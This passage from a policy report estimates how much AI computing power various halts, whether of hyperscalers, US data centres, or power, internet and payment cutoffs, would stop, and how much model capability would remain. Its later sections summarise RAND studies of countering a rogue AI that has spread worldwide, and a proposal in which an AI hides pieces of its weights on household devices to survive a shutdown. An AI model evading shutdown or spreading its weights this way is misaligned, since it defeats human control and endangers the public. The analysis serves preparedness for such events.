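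The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That was still Epoch AI's latest figure at the end of November 2026, but it is approximate, since an Epoch AI newsletter put the same companies' share at "about two-thirds". Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest belonged to SpaceXAI, smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, and a large group that Epoch AI labels "Other".

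These shares depend a good deal on the unit of measurement and on what counts as AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, which raises China's share to around 11 percent, presumably because Chinese companies own chips that do less work per watt. The total excludes gaming cards, laptops and phones. Earlier, this report roughly estimated the theoretical capacity of the world's gaming cards at 15 million H100-equivalents. Including gaming cards would lower the hyperscalers' share from 71 percent to about 41 percent.

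### Counting the buildings

An authority that wanted to shut down data centers would need addresses as well as owners' names. The best public list is Epoch AI's, which at the end of November 2026 had 99 sites with computers that could draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest were all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
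| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the extrapolated world total. They average 1.1 million per gigawatt, and at that rate all 99 sites would have about 17 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the data centers on its list held 45 percent of the world's AI computing power on November 6, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Shutting them all down might therefore leave between 22 and 70 percent of that power running. In September, Epoch AI's estimate for 86 sites was 44 percent.

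At its launch, the list had 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By March 2026, the list covered 26 percent. Much of the increase came from researchers finding sites that already existed, so the growth does not mean that computing power is becoming concentrated in fewer places.

The researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation usually distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. When they don't know how many chips are inside, they estimate the number from the site's power and the owner's recent purchases, as they did for Huawei's data center at Horinger:

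*Number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)*

The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80 percent of the time, but larger errors can happen. For one Microsoft site in Wisconsin, misidentified cooling equipment led to an implausible first estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

This method is better at finding very large sites than ordinary ones. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. The list also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, and it often misses sites below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would have about 110,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Horinger site, if its chips were as efficient as those in the five largest sites.

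### What the chips are doing

Five of the best-known AI developers together appear to use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or about 38 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time, assuming that chips take one quarter to install. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips among its businesses.

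Much of the remaining computing capacity is used for work that few people would consider dangerous enough to stop. Google uses about half its machine-learning capacity for its cloud business, which includes renting chips to other companies. Meta was using roughly half its chips in mid-2025 to choose advertisements and posts, according to outside estimates. Other companies run open-weight models or use AI to generate video, control robots or study proteins.

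A halt limited to the five leading developers might stop 38 percent of AI computing power, little more than half as much as a halt of the hyperscalers. But it would have a far greater effect on which models are available. If the developers' cloud partners stopped too, all of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's hosted models would become unavailable, while a halt of the hyperscalers alone could leave some of them running elsewhere.

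### Share of actual use

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of AI use by type of model. The best substitutes come from gateways, services that let a programmer send requests to many companies' models through one account. Gateways count the tokens each model reads and writes.

Open-weight models' share of traffic and spending rose rapidly during 2026 on a gateway run by the American software company Vercel. In July, they handled 36 percent of tokens but accounted for only 8.6 percent of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). In August, they reached 56 percent of tokens and 14 percent of spending (TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). By September, they accounted for more than 71 percent of tokens and about 23 percent of spending, as relayed in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter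 *Chart of the Week*.

Open-weight models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending because they are cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token in July, and it handled more tokens than any other model. Anthropic handled 30 percent of tokens and received 65 percent of spending. Spending is probably the better guide to what customers would miss most, since they paid extra for models they could have replaced with much cheaper ones by changing one line of code. For some dangers, however, tokens from a cheap model may matter as much as tokens from an expensive one.

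OpenRouter, a larger gateway, has had a similar shift. The investor Tunguz found that in mid-2026 open-weight models produced 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that OpenRouter handled 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, with 86.74 trillion going to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones. That leaves 66 trillion tokens, or 39 percent, unaccounted for. The reported growth rates are also odd, because Chinese use rose by 51 percent in a week and American use by 17 percent, while the total rose by less than 4 percent. Perhaps the national figures cover only the most popular models, and some models joined that list during the week.

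OpenRouter's traffic doesn't seem to be a representative cross-section of how people use language models, although *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion of its tokens, describes it as one. The study's announcement, a16z's *State of AI*, puts OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's service for programmers alone averaged 8.6 trillion a day that October. Neither ChatGPT's users nor people whose searches Google answers with AI go through a gateway like OpenRouter.

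By October 2026, OpenRouter had grown to about 25 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's May newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures equivalent to about 100 trillion a day for Google and, from an estimate by the publication Exponential View, about 430 trillion for all providers. OpenRouter's October traffic would be about 6 percent of that spring total, and a smaller share of the world's October traffic, since the total was growing roughly tenfold a year. Vercel handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, well under 1 percent of the world's traffic. People who use gateways are also unusually likely to compare prices and change models. Open-weight models' share of worldwide use is therefore probably much lower than 70 percent, but nobody has good enough data to say how much lower.

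Even a perfect count of open-weight use would not give the share that would survive a halt, because most of these tokens come from data centers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that businesses often use open-weight models as hosted services. Vercel's open-weight share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serving their own models, so a halt that reached those four companies' servers would stop every token in that 71 percent.

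After a shutdown, users of an open-weight model could keep using the same weights through another provider or on their own machines, while users of a hosted model could only switch to a different model. The open-weight share is therefore a rough guide to how much use could resume unchanged, if enough computing power were left. It excludes people who already run models on their own computers, because their requests never pass through a gateway.

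### Four possible halts

The table below applies the best available shares to a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the rounded figure for March 2026. Using the extrapolated total for November would almost double the remaining compute and the number of copies.

For the hyperscalers, the share stopped is the 71 percent they owned at the end of 2025, including their data centers abroad. For the United States and China, it comes from the estimate in the previous section that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining compute is then:

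*20 million × (1 − share stopped)*

Nobody has measured how much of the world's computing power is in large data centers, so the table uses a guess of 90 percent. If the actual share is 70 percent, a shutdown would leave three times as much computing power running as the table shows, and if it is 99 percent, a tenth as much.

The number of copies that could still run is the remaining compute, measured in H100s, divided by eight, because eight H100s can hold one copy of a trillion-parameter open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 or its successor K2.6. This rule also works fairly well for newer equipment. Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, can perform 720 million billion 4-bit operations a second, or about half as many at 8 bits. That makes it equal to 182 H100s, or 23 copies by this rule. Its 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold 26 copies of the half-terabyte model,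 with almost no room for conversations.

| What stops | Share stopped | Remaining compute, H100-equivalents | Copies it could run | Best model still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers | 71% (estimate) | 5.8 million | 725,000 | Probably one of the best hosted models, on other companies' chips |
| All US data centers | 72% (estimate) | 5.6 million | 700,000 | At least the best open-weight model; a better hosted one if copies run abroad |
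| All US and Chinese data centers | 82% (estimate) | 3.6 million | 450,000 | The same |
| Every large data center worldwide | 90% (assumption) | 2 million | 250,000 | The best open-weight model, unless a developer keeps a hosted one on a small site |

Halting either the hyperscalers or all US data centers would leave almost the same amount of computing power running, but on different machines. If only the hyperscalers halted, Colossus 2 would still be running in Tennessee. Halting all US data centers would shut it down, but Google's and Microsoft's data centers in Europe and Asia could continue. The hyperscalers' chips and the chips in US data centers overlap heavily, but nobody has published the size of the overlap because Epoch AI's ownership data do not record where the chips are.

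Halting every large data center would leave nearly two-thirds fewer copies than halting only those in the US, but the minimum remaining capability would be the same. That minimum is the capability of the best open-weight model, which has trailed the best hosted models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even stopping 99.999 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 200, enough for 25 copies.

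This number of copies is a maximum, because the calculation assumes that every remaining chip is in a suitable group of at least eight, that its owner is willing to run a language model on it, and that nobody is using it for something else. A larger model would need more memory, so fewer copies could run.

### How much use the remaining chips could support

A 90 percent cut in computing power might reduce the use of language models by less than 90 percent. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI estimates how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It bases the estimate on the memory and arithmetic limits described earlier, adjusted to match 111 test runs of the previous version, K2.5, on real machines. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one GB200 rack can write about 400,000 tokens a second, or about 2,200 per H100-equivalent.

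At that rate, the 2 million H100-equivalents left after every large data center shut down could generate about 4.4 billion tokens a second. Exponential View estimates worldwide traffic at about 5 billion tokens a second, but this seems to include input as well as output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, output is only about 560 million tokens a second. The remaining tenth of the chips could then, in principle, produce several times as much text as everyone was using in the spring of 2026.

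In practice, the remaining chips would produce much less. The estimate assumes Nvidia's newest linked racks, but many of the remaining chips would be older and in small groups. It also assumes short requests. Agents that work through large amounts of code may need 128,000 tokens of input, which reduces Epoch AI's estimate of output by a factor of 40. Demand has also been growing about three times as fast as capacity. Still, a small share of today's chips could clearly handle a large share of today's conversations if their owners stopped using them for other work.

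Which uses of AI continued after a shutdown of the major data centers would depend largely on price. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, when supply was only tight, and a shutdown would raise them far more. Free chatbots and low-value automated jobs would probably disappear first or move to small models, while anyone able to pay the higher prices could continue much as before.

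### Owners, renters and partners' clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026 and later agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it has also rented capacity from SpaceX.

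If the hyperscalers stopped, the leading developers could use the machines covered by these contracts. They would have to copy their weights there, if they had not already, and serve far fewer customers. But 300,000 H100-equivalents could hold tens of thousands of copies of a trillion-parameter model. The developers do not disclose the size of their best models, so the true number could be much lower, but it would hardly be zero. Stopping the hyperscalers would therefore reduce remaining capability only if the developers agreed to stop as well, or if governments also ordered SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and similar companies to stop.

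Hosted models also run on clouds that their developers do not operate. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that counting Microsoft's copies would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's computing power, and at most 50 percent. For the end of 2025, that is roughly 440,000 H100-equivalents, and at most about 870,000, on top of the 1.74 million given above. OpenAI has no operational control over those machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it also stopped receiving a share of the revenue after a renegotiation in April 2026.

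An order to OpenAI alone might leave its models running at Microsoft. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, its partners withdrew it too, and governments could include partners in an order from the start. Microsoft also rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds, so an order covering only the chips it owns would miss part of what its customers use. It would be safer to address a halt to everyone who operates the machines, holds the weights, or sells access to the models.

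### Dangers that depend on volume

Losing 90 percent of computing power would reduce harms that depend on how many people can afford to use AI, such as mass fraud and fake images. These harms may fall by less than 90 percent, because a small model on a home computer can often do this kind of work.

The world's total computing power hardly matters to a single well-funded user. A group that wanted to run 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model around the clock to search software for flaws would need about 800 H100-equivalents, or 0.04 percent of what would remain after a halt of every large data center. A server with eight B200s can hold two copies, so at the mid-2026 price of $50 an hour per server, the group would pay $60,000 a day. If the halt made chips ten times as expensive, the cost would rise to $600,000 a day, which a government could afford but most criminals could not for long.

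For someone who needs only one dangerous answer, such as help with a step in making a weapon, a single copy is enough.

A loss of computing power would affect the development of new models more than any other activity. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, so halting its chips would stop as much research as service. The effect on development also depends on which chips remain. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, Colossus 2 alone could match the estimated training computation of Grok 4 in about ten days, and it could still do so if only the five hyperscalers were halted. Halting every large data center would prevent this, even if it left a third as much computing power overall, because the remaining chips would be scattered over many small sites.

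## Electricity, internet and payment controls over the remaining machines

A halt that closed every large data center would leave small clouds, office servers, desktops, laptops and phones running. To stop these too, an authority would have to cut off what they need: electricity, often a network connection, and sometimes a way to pay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so they cannot be shut off at a single point. Developers are therefore adding several layers of protection, and OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would work only on systems that OpenAI runs.

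### Cutting the electricity

The computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, can draw 1,246 megawatts, about as much as a million American homes use on average. A load that size needs high-voltage lines and a large substation, and the grid company monitors it continuously. Engineers can disconnect such a site within minutes by opening a few switches. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut their load in an emergency, although the law is meant to protect the grid.

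Disconnecting a site from the grid doesn't necessarily stop its computers. Batteries take over at once and power the site for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The fuel tanks often hold enough for a day or two, and after that the site needs deliveries that are hard to hide. At full power, the 230 megawatts of backup generators at Huawei's Horinger data center would burn about 1.5 million liters of diesel a day, which would take some 50 tanker trucks to deliver. Gas turbines can run for as long as a pipeline supplies them, and SpaceXAI has used them to power its sites in the Memphis area. If the owner of such a site refused to cooperate, an authority would have to cut off both its gas and its grid power, or send police into the building.

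Smaller machines are much harder to pick out by their power use:

| Machine | Power in use | Similar load | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | A million American homes | Any model, in very many copies |
| Server with eight H100s | 10 kW | A home car charger | One copy of a trillion-parameter model |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 0.7 kW | A small electric heater | A 27-billion-parameter model |
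| Laptop | 0.1 kW | An old light bulb | Up to 27 billion parameters, if it has enough memory |

A server with eight H100s poses the biggest problem for a halt, because it can run one of the best open-weight models but draws too little power to stand out in an office building, factory or university. In a small data center, the operator can often switch off a single rack remotely. This is the most selective form of power control, but someone has to know which rack to switch off. The utility can usually disconnect only the whole building, which may also hold a hospital's records or a bank's payment system.

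A desktop running a model around the clock would use about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, more than half of what an average American home uses. The household would notice this on its bill, but the utility would see only a rise in the total, which could also come from an electric heater, a hot tub or an electric car. Occasional use would be even harder to detect. At the top speed of an RTX 5090 running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 1,000-token reply takes about 8 seconds and uses 1.6 watt-hours, so 50 replies a day would use less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour.

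Searching meter data for AI users would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in a thousand of America's 130 million households runs a model heavily, and that a program analyzing the meter data catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 117,000 households correctly and 1.3 million incorrectly, so only one in twelve flagged households would be running a model heavily. These rates are invented, but inspectors relying on even a much better program would visit many innocent people.

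China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because mining is a much more conspicuous use of electricity than a home AI model. Mining machines run constantly and often draw around 3 kilowatts each. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, just after the ban, but was back at 22 percent in September. The estimate relies on network addresses, so some of the fall and recovery may only reflect miners temporarily hiding their location. Still, the ban apparently failed to stop mining, even though China is a powerful state with control over its grid.

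If an authority couldn't find the machines, it could cut power to whole districts. That would stop most desktops at once, along with refrigerators, water pumps and medical equipment. It would also take down much of the internet. Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* (2025) notes this effect in describing a massive power outage in Spain that spring. A laptop could keep running a model for an hour or two. A typical home battery of 13.5 kilowatt-hours could run a desktop continuously for about 19 hours, enough for more than 8,000 replies, and solar panels or a small gasoline generator could recharge it. Machines without backup power would still have their models on disk when the power came back.

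### Cutting the internet connection

Governments can shut down a national internet quickly if they control the companies that provide it. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the communications regulator instructed mobile operators to shut down internet access nationwide, according to Cloudflare, which measures internet traffic worldwide. Some governments schedule shutdowns around national exams. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare recorded ten such outages in Sudan over eleven days in April and three in Iraq in June. A shutdown would be harder in countries with thousands of independent networks and many international connections.

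Iran provides a much longer test. Its government cut internet access in January 2026, during mass protests, and again after the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. *Iran Restores Partial Internet After 88-Day Blackout, NetBlocks Reports* (Reed, 2026) cites reports that connectivity fell to about 3 percent of normal in the first shutdown, and a finding by the monitoring group NetBlocks that it fell below 1 percent in the second. Access began to return on May 26, the 88th day of the second shutdown.

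During Iran's internet shutdown, most of the country's addresses stayed in the tables that tell other networks where to send traffic, but the traffic itself disappeared, according to Cloudflare (2026). This suggests that the authorities filtered traffic or let through only approved users, rather than simply disconnecting the country. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) describes such a list, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that senior officials had special SIM cards for the global internet and that the government later gave them to people in some professions.

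Accounts differ on how much still worked inside Iran during its internet shutdowns. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Chatham House, 2026) explains that banking, local apps and some peer-to-peer tools had kept working in earlier blackouts, but not in January's. *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) reports that during the second shutdown, domestic services ran on the country's internal network while the government blocked connections to the rest of the world. The accounts cover different months, so both may be right. A working internal network leaves a large gap in control over AI, because a server inside the country could still offer an open-weight model to anyone on that network, and a domestic website could still distribute the weights.

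A shutdown of international connections mainly stops people from downloading weights from foreign hubs, using hosted models abroad, renting foreign chips, and pooling computers across borders. These activities need very different amounts of data. The Los Angeles Times reports that some people in Tehran paid about $7.50 per gigabyte during the shutdown, about 100 times the rate afterward, when 30 gigabytes cost about $2.25. The table shows what several uses of AI would cost at the higher price. The figure for pooled machines is based on the 29 kilobytes per token that the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM passes between machines.

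| Activity | Data sent | Cost at $7.50 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token reply from a hosted model | About 5 kilobytes of text | Far less than a cent |
| The same reply from 14 pooled machines | About 400 megabytes | $3 |
| Downloading a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 14 gigabytes | $105 |
| Downloading a one-terabyte model | 1,000 gigabytes | $7,500 |
| Reply from a model already on a disk | None | Nothing |

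Most Iranians could not get a connection to the outside world at any price, so the table shows only which activities suffer most when connections become scarce. A weak or expensive link is enough to send questions to a hosted model, but large downloads and pooled networks become impractical much sooner as connections worsen. Gulf Times' *How Iranians are communicating in the face of internet blackout* cites NetBlocks' research chief as saying that 1 percent of Iran's usual connectivity was still large in absolute terms. Arab News' *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026) reports that people also used Starlink satellite terminals during the January protests, although the government tried to jam them.

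There is a little evidence on how people used AI in these conditions. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives* recommended running two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, on local hardware during the January shutdown. It also listed ChatGPT and DeepSeek among the few websites that still worked. If so, a shutdown meant to control information left two of the world's best-known hosted models available. The post gives no user numbers, so it shows that people could run local models but not how many did. Friends could also pass the model files on by portable drive.

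A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as high. At that rate, the direct cost over 88 days would be $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Reed cites a NetBlocks estimate of about $1.8 billion, or $20 million a day. Both estimates are rough, partly because the war was damaging the economy at the same time. An expert quoted by DW estimated that the disruption affected around 70 percent of Iranian businesses and that online businesses lost 50 to 90 percent of their revenue.

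Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day at market exchange rates, so the Chamber of Commerce figure is between 3 and 4 percent of output. The same share of American output would be about $3 billion a day, and the cost would probably be higher because American companies rely more on online services. Internet use in Iran was slow to recover. On the first full day after access returned, NetBlocks found that connectivity was at 86 percent of its earlier level, but the analysis firm Kentik put traffic at only 40 percent. According to IT Brief New Zealand, traffic later reached as much as 90 percent of its pre-outage level, then settled at about 59 percent.

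An authority mainly worried about new downloads could block the main model hubs and leave everything else online. This would cost much less than a national internet shutdown and might deter most casual users, though anyone with a VPN could get around it. A full shutdown would also give the authority control over rented machines and pooled networks, but not over a laptop that already has the model.

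### Cutting off payments

When a customer pays for an AI service by card, the payment goes through the customer's bank, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the seller's bank, often with a payment processor in between. Any of them can refuse the transaction. App stores can also block subscriptions bought through phone apps, because they process the payments as well as distribute the apps. These companies can cut off a seller within hours or days without affecting neighboring businesses, so the harm to the public is small compared with that of a power or internet cut. However, lawful customers may lose access and have little chance to appeal.

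Payment companies have already influenced which AI models a hub carries. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. It also lost its card processor that month because of the site's sexual content, but it stayed online and looked for other ways to take money, including cryptocurrency. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, also kept publishing after Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling its donations in December 2010, although it said it lost 95 percent of its revenue. Financial pressure can therefore shrink an organization or change its rules without closing it.

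Payment controls would work best against small clouds and rental marketplaces, whose customers pay by the hour and would lose access to the machines soon after their credit ran out. The controls have little effect on open-weight models, which are usually free to download. A person who already owns a suitable computer needs only electricity to run one. Running a 0.7-kilowatt desktop all year would cost about $1,000 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the owner would pay through an ordinary household bill that no bank could identify as spending on AI.

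Cryptocurrency is a partial way around banks and needs little bandwidth, since a simple Bitcoin transaction is only a few hundred bytes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity was about 20 percent of its usual level when Iran's second shutdown began and above 75 percent when it ended. For most of that time, internet traffic was below 1 percent of earlier levels. The transaction data can't show whether ordinary households could reach their wallets, so much of the activity may have come from people with privileged access.

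Even so, most people buy cryptocurrency through exchanges that check their identity, and companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze those tokens. Tornado Cash lost most of its deposits once using it became legally risky, even though its contracts kept running. Payment controls would probably drive away most businesses and casual customers in the same way. A determined group could still find a cloud provider that accepted cryptocurrency, or buy used graphics cards for cash.

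### RAND's study of three last resorts

Some researchers have considered much more drastic measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organization RAND, deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers. He told Vox that when these scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

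The first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces a burst of radio energy that creates high voltages in wires. At the peak strength used in planning, 50,000 volts per meter, even a one-centimeter antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. The only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off such a weapon.

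The strong part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would therefore take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The attack would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

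An electromagnetic pulse also seems poorly suited to removing distributed models. Vermeer notes that devices attached to long cables are more vulnerable because longer wires pick up more energy. Unplugged laptops and external drives would therefore be among the equipment most likely to survive, and people might keep copies of the weights on them.

The second option is to shut down the global internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

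- *Routing.* The networks that make up the internet use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and many are in other countries.
- *Names.* The domain name system (DNS) converts a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the easier target. But other servers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
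- *Physical connections.* Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, however, and satellites and private links would still work.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. They might slow its spread, but people would then have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet. Losing DNS would probably hinder ordinary users more than it would hinder a capable AI, because DNS exists mainly for people's convenience.

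The third option is to release specialized AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into other people's computers, and a hunter under strict human control might be too limited to succeed. But the hunter could have the use of whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever computers it could find. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist, and they could get out of control themselves.

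He finds that none of the three is likely to be reliable, even if governments accept great damage. He concludes that governments should plan together and, above all, prevent such a crisis. The study is a preliminary analysis by one researcher, without simulations or tests, and it assumes an extremely capable opponent. A weaker system might, for example, fail to find new routes after a loss of DNS. But some of the obstacles, such as the number of nuclear explosions required and the many foreign companies that run the internet, don't depend on how capable the AI is.

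### How officials responded in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND also tested how people might make such decisions. Each had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior national security officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators found that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

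In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, who operated them, or what else would fail if those systems went offline. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and similar machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software. Two groups also discussed the implications for security and civil rights.

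Participants also struggled to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they favored military preparations, but against a rogue AI they wanted rapid cooperation with China to secure networks, and they saw these responses as incompatible. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI that had already spread so widely might be nearly impossible. The AI's spread was a premise of the scenario, so the exercises are not independent evidence that an AI could spread that far. They are better evidence of what officials would lack, starting with a list of what to switch off.

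*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that open-source models are harder to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight. An authority might therefore not notice a dangerous downloaded model until the model had acquired other computers, when containment would be less likely to work.

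### Preparing society to endure a shutdown

Leaders may hesitate to cut power or communications even when necessary, because so many people depend on these services. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes making society better able to endure such measures, so that they would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to use them. He divides responses into three classes of increasing severity. The first affects at most a single data center, the second includes regional compute shutdowns and network cuts, and the third includes widespread power cuts, which he expects would cause catastrophic harm.

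Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the measures themselves would do. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out how much of the harm the measures would prevent. A measure that costs *C* and prevents a fraction *f* of an expected harm *H* is worthwhile only when *f* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose an internet shutdown costs $3 billion but prevents only a fifth of the harm because many copies of the model are already on people's disks. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeded $15 billion.

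Gruetzemacher points out that if people restore the network before removing the rogue AI, they face the same threat again. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a program that reassembles them when the news shows that controls are easing. That scenario is speculative, and he accepts that an AI spread over so many devices might be too slow to work well. Owners of ordinary open-weight models can restart them without any such plan. A temporary cut could give people time to fix vulnerable software or find a particular server, but keeping all these models off would require keeping the cut in place.

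He recommends planning for food, medicine and backup power, and changing some machines in advance so that they are easier to stop. Autonomous robots could need regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, and large power plants could have physical switches that no hacker could bypass. He considers this preparation politically feasible and says it could start now, but he also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so it may be harder than he suggests. He hopes credible shutdown plans would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but this would work only if the AI could judge the risk and cared about surviving.

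Some preparations for a long outage would also make it harder for an authority to stop the machines. A home battery can run a desktop computer as easily as a refrigerator, and a company with generators for its office can keep its servers running too. Stocks of food and medicine don't have this drawback, and Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest preparation to start with.

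## How the balance changes over time

The five hyperscalers own a growing share of the world's AI chips, but the models that run outside their control also get better every year. The hyperscalers' share of AI computing power had risen from 63 to 71 percent by the end of 2025, but the computing power they didn't own grew too. Even if the whole change in shares had happened in 2025, when the world's total tripled, the computing power they didn't own would have grown about 2.4-fold that year.

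The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI's scores for some leading open-weight models show how much they improved in less than three years:

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |

If every hosted model had disappeared in July 2023, the best model left would have been Llama 2 70B, which scored far below GPT-4's 126. In April 2026, it would have been Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly above GPT-5, the best hosted model in August 2025. The scores are uncertain (the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), but the capability that would remain has clearly risen. It is also unlikely to fall, because the older weights stay available whatever developers do next.

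### How far open-weight models trail

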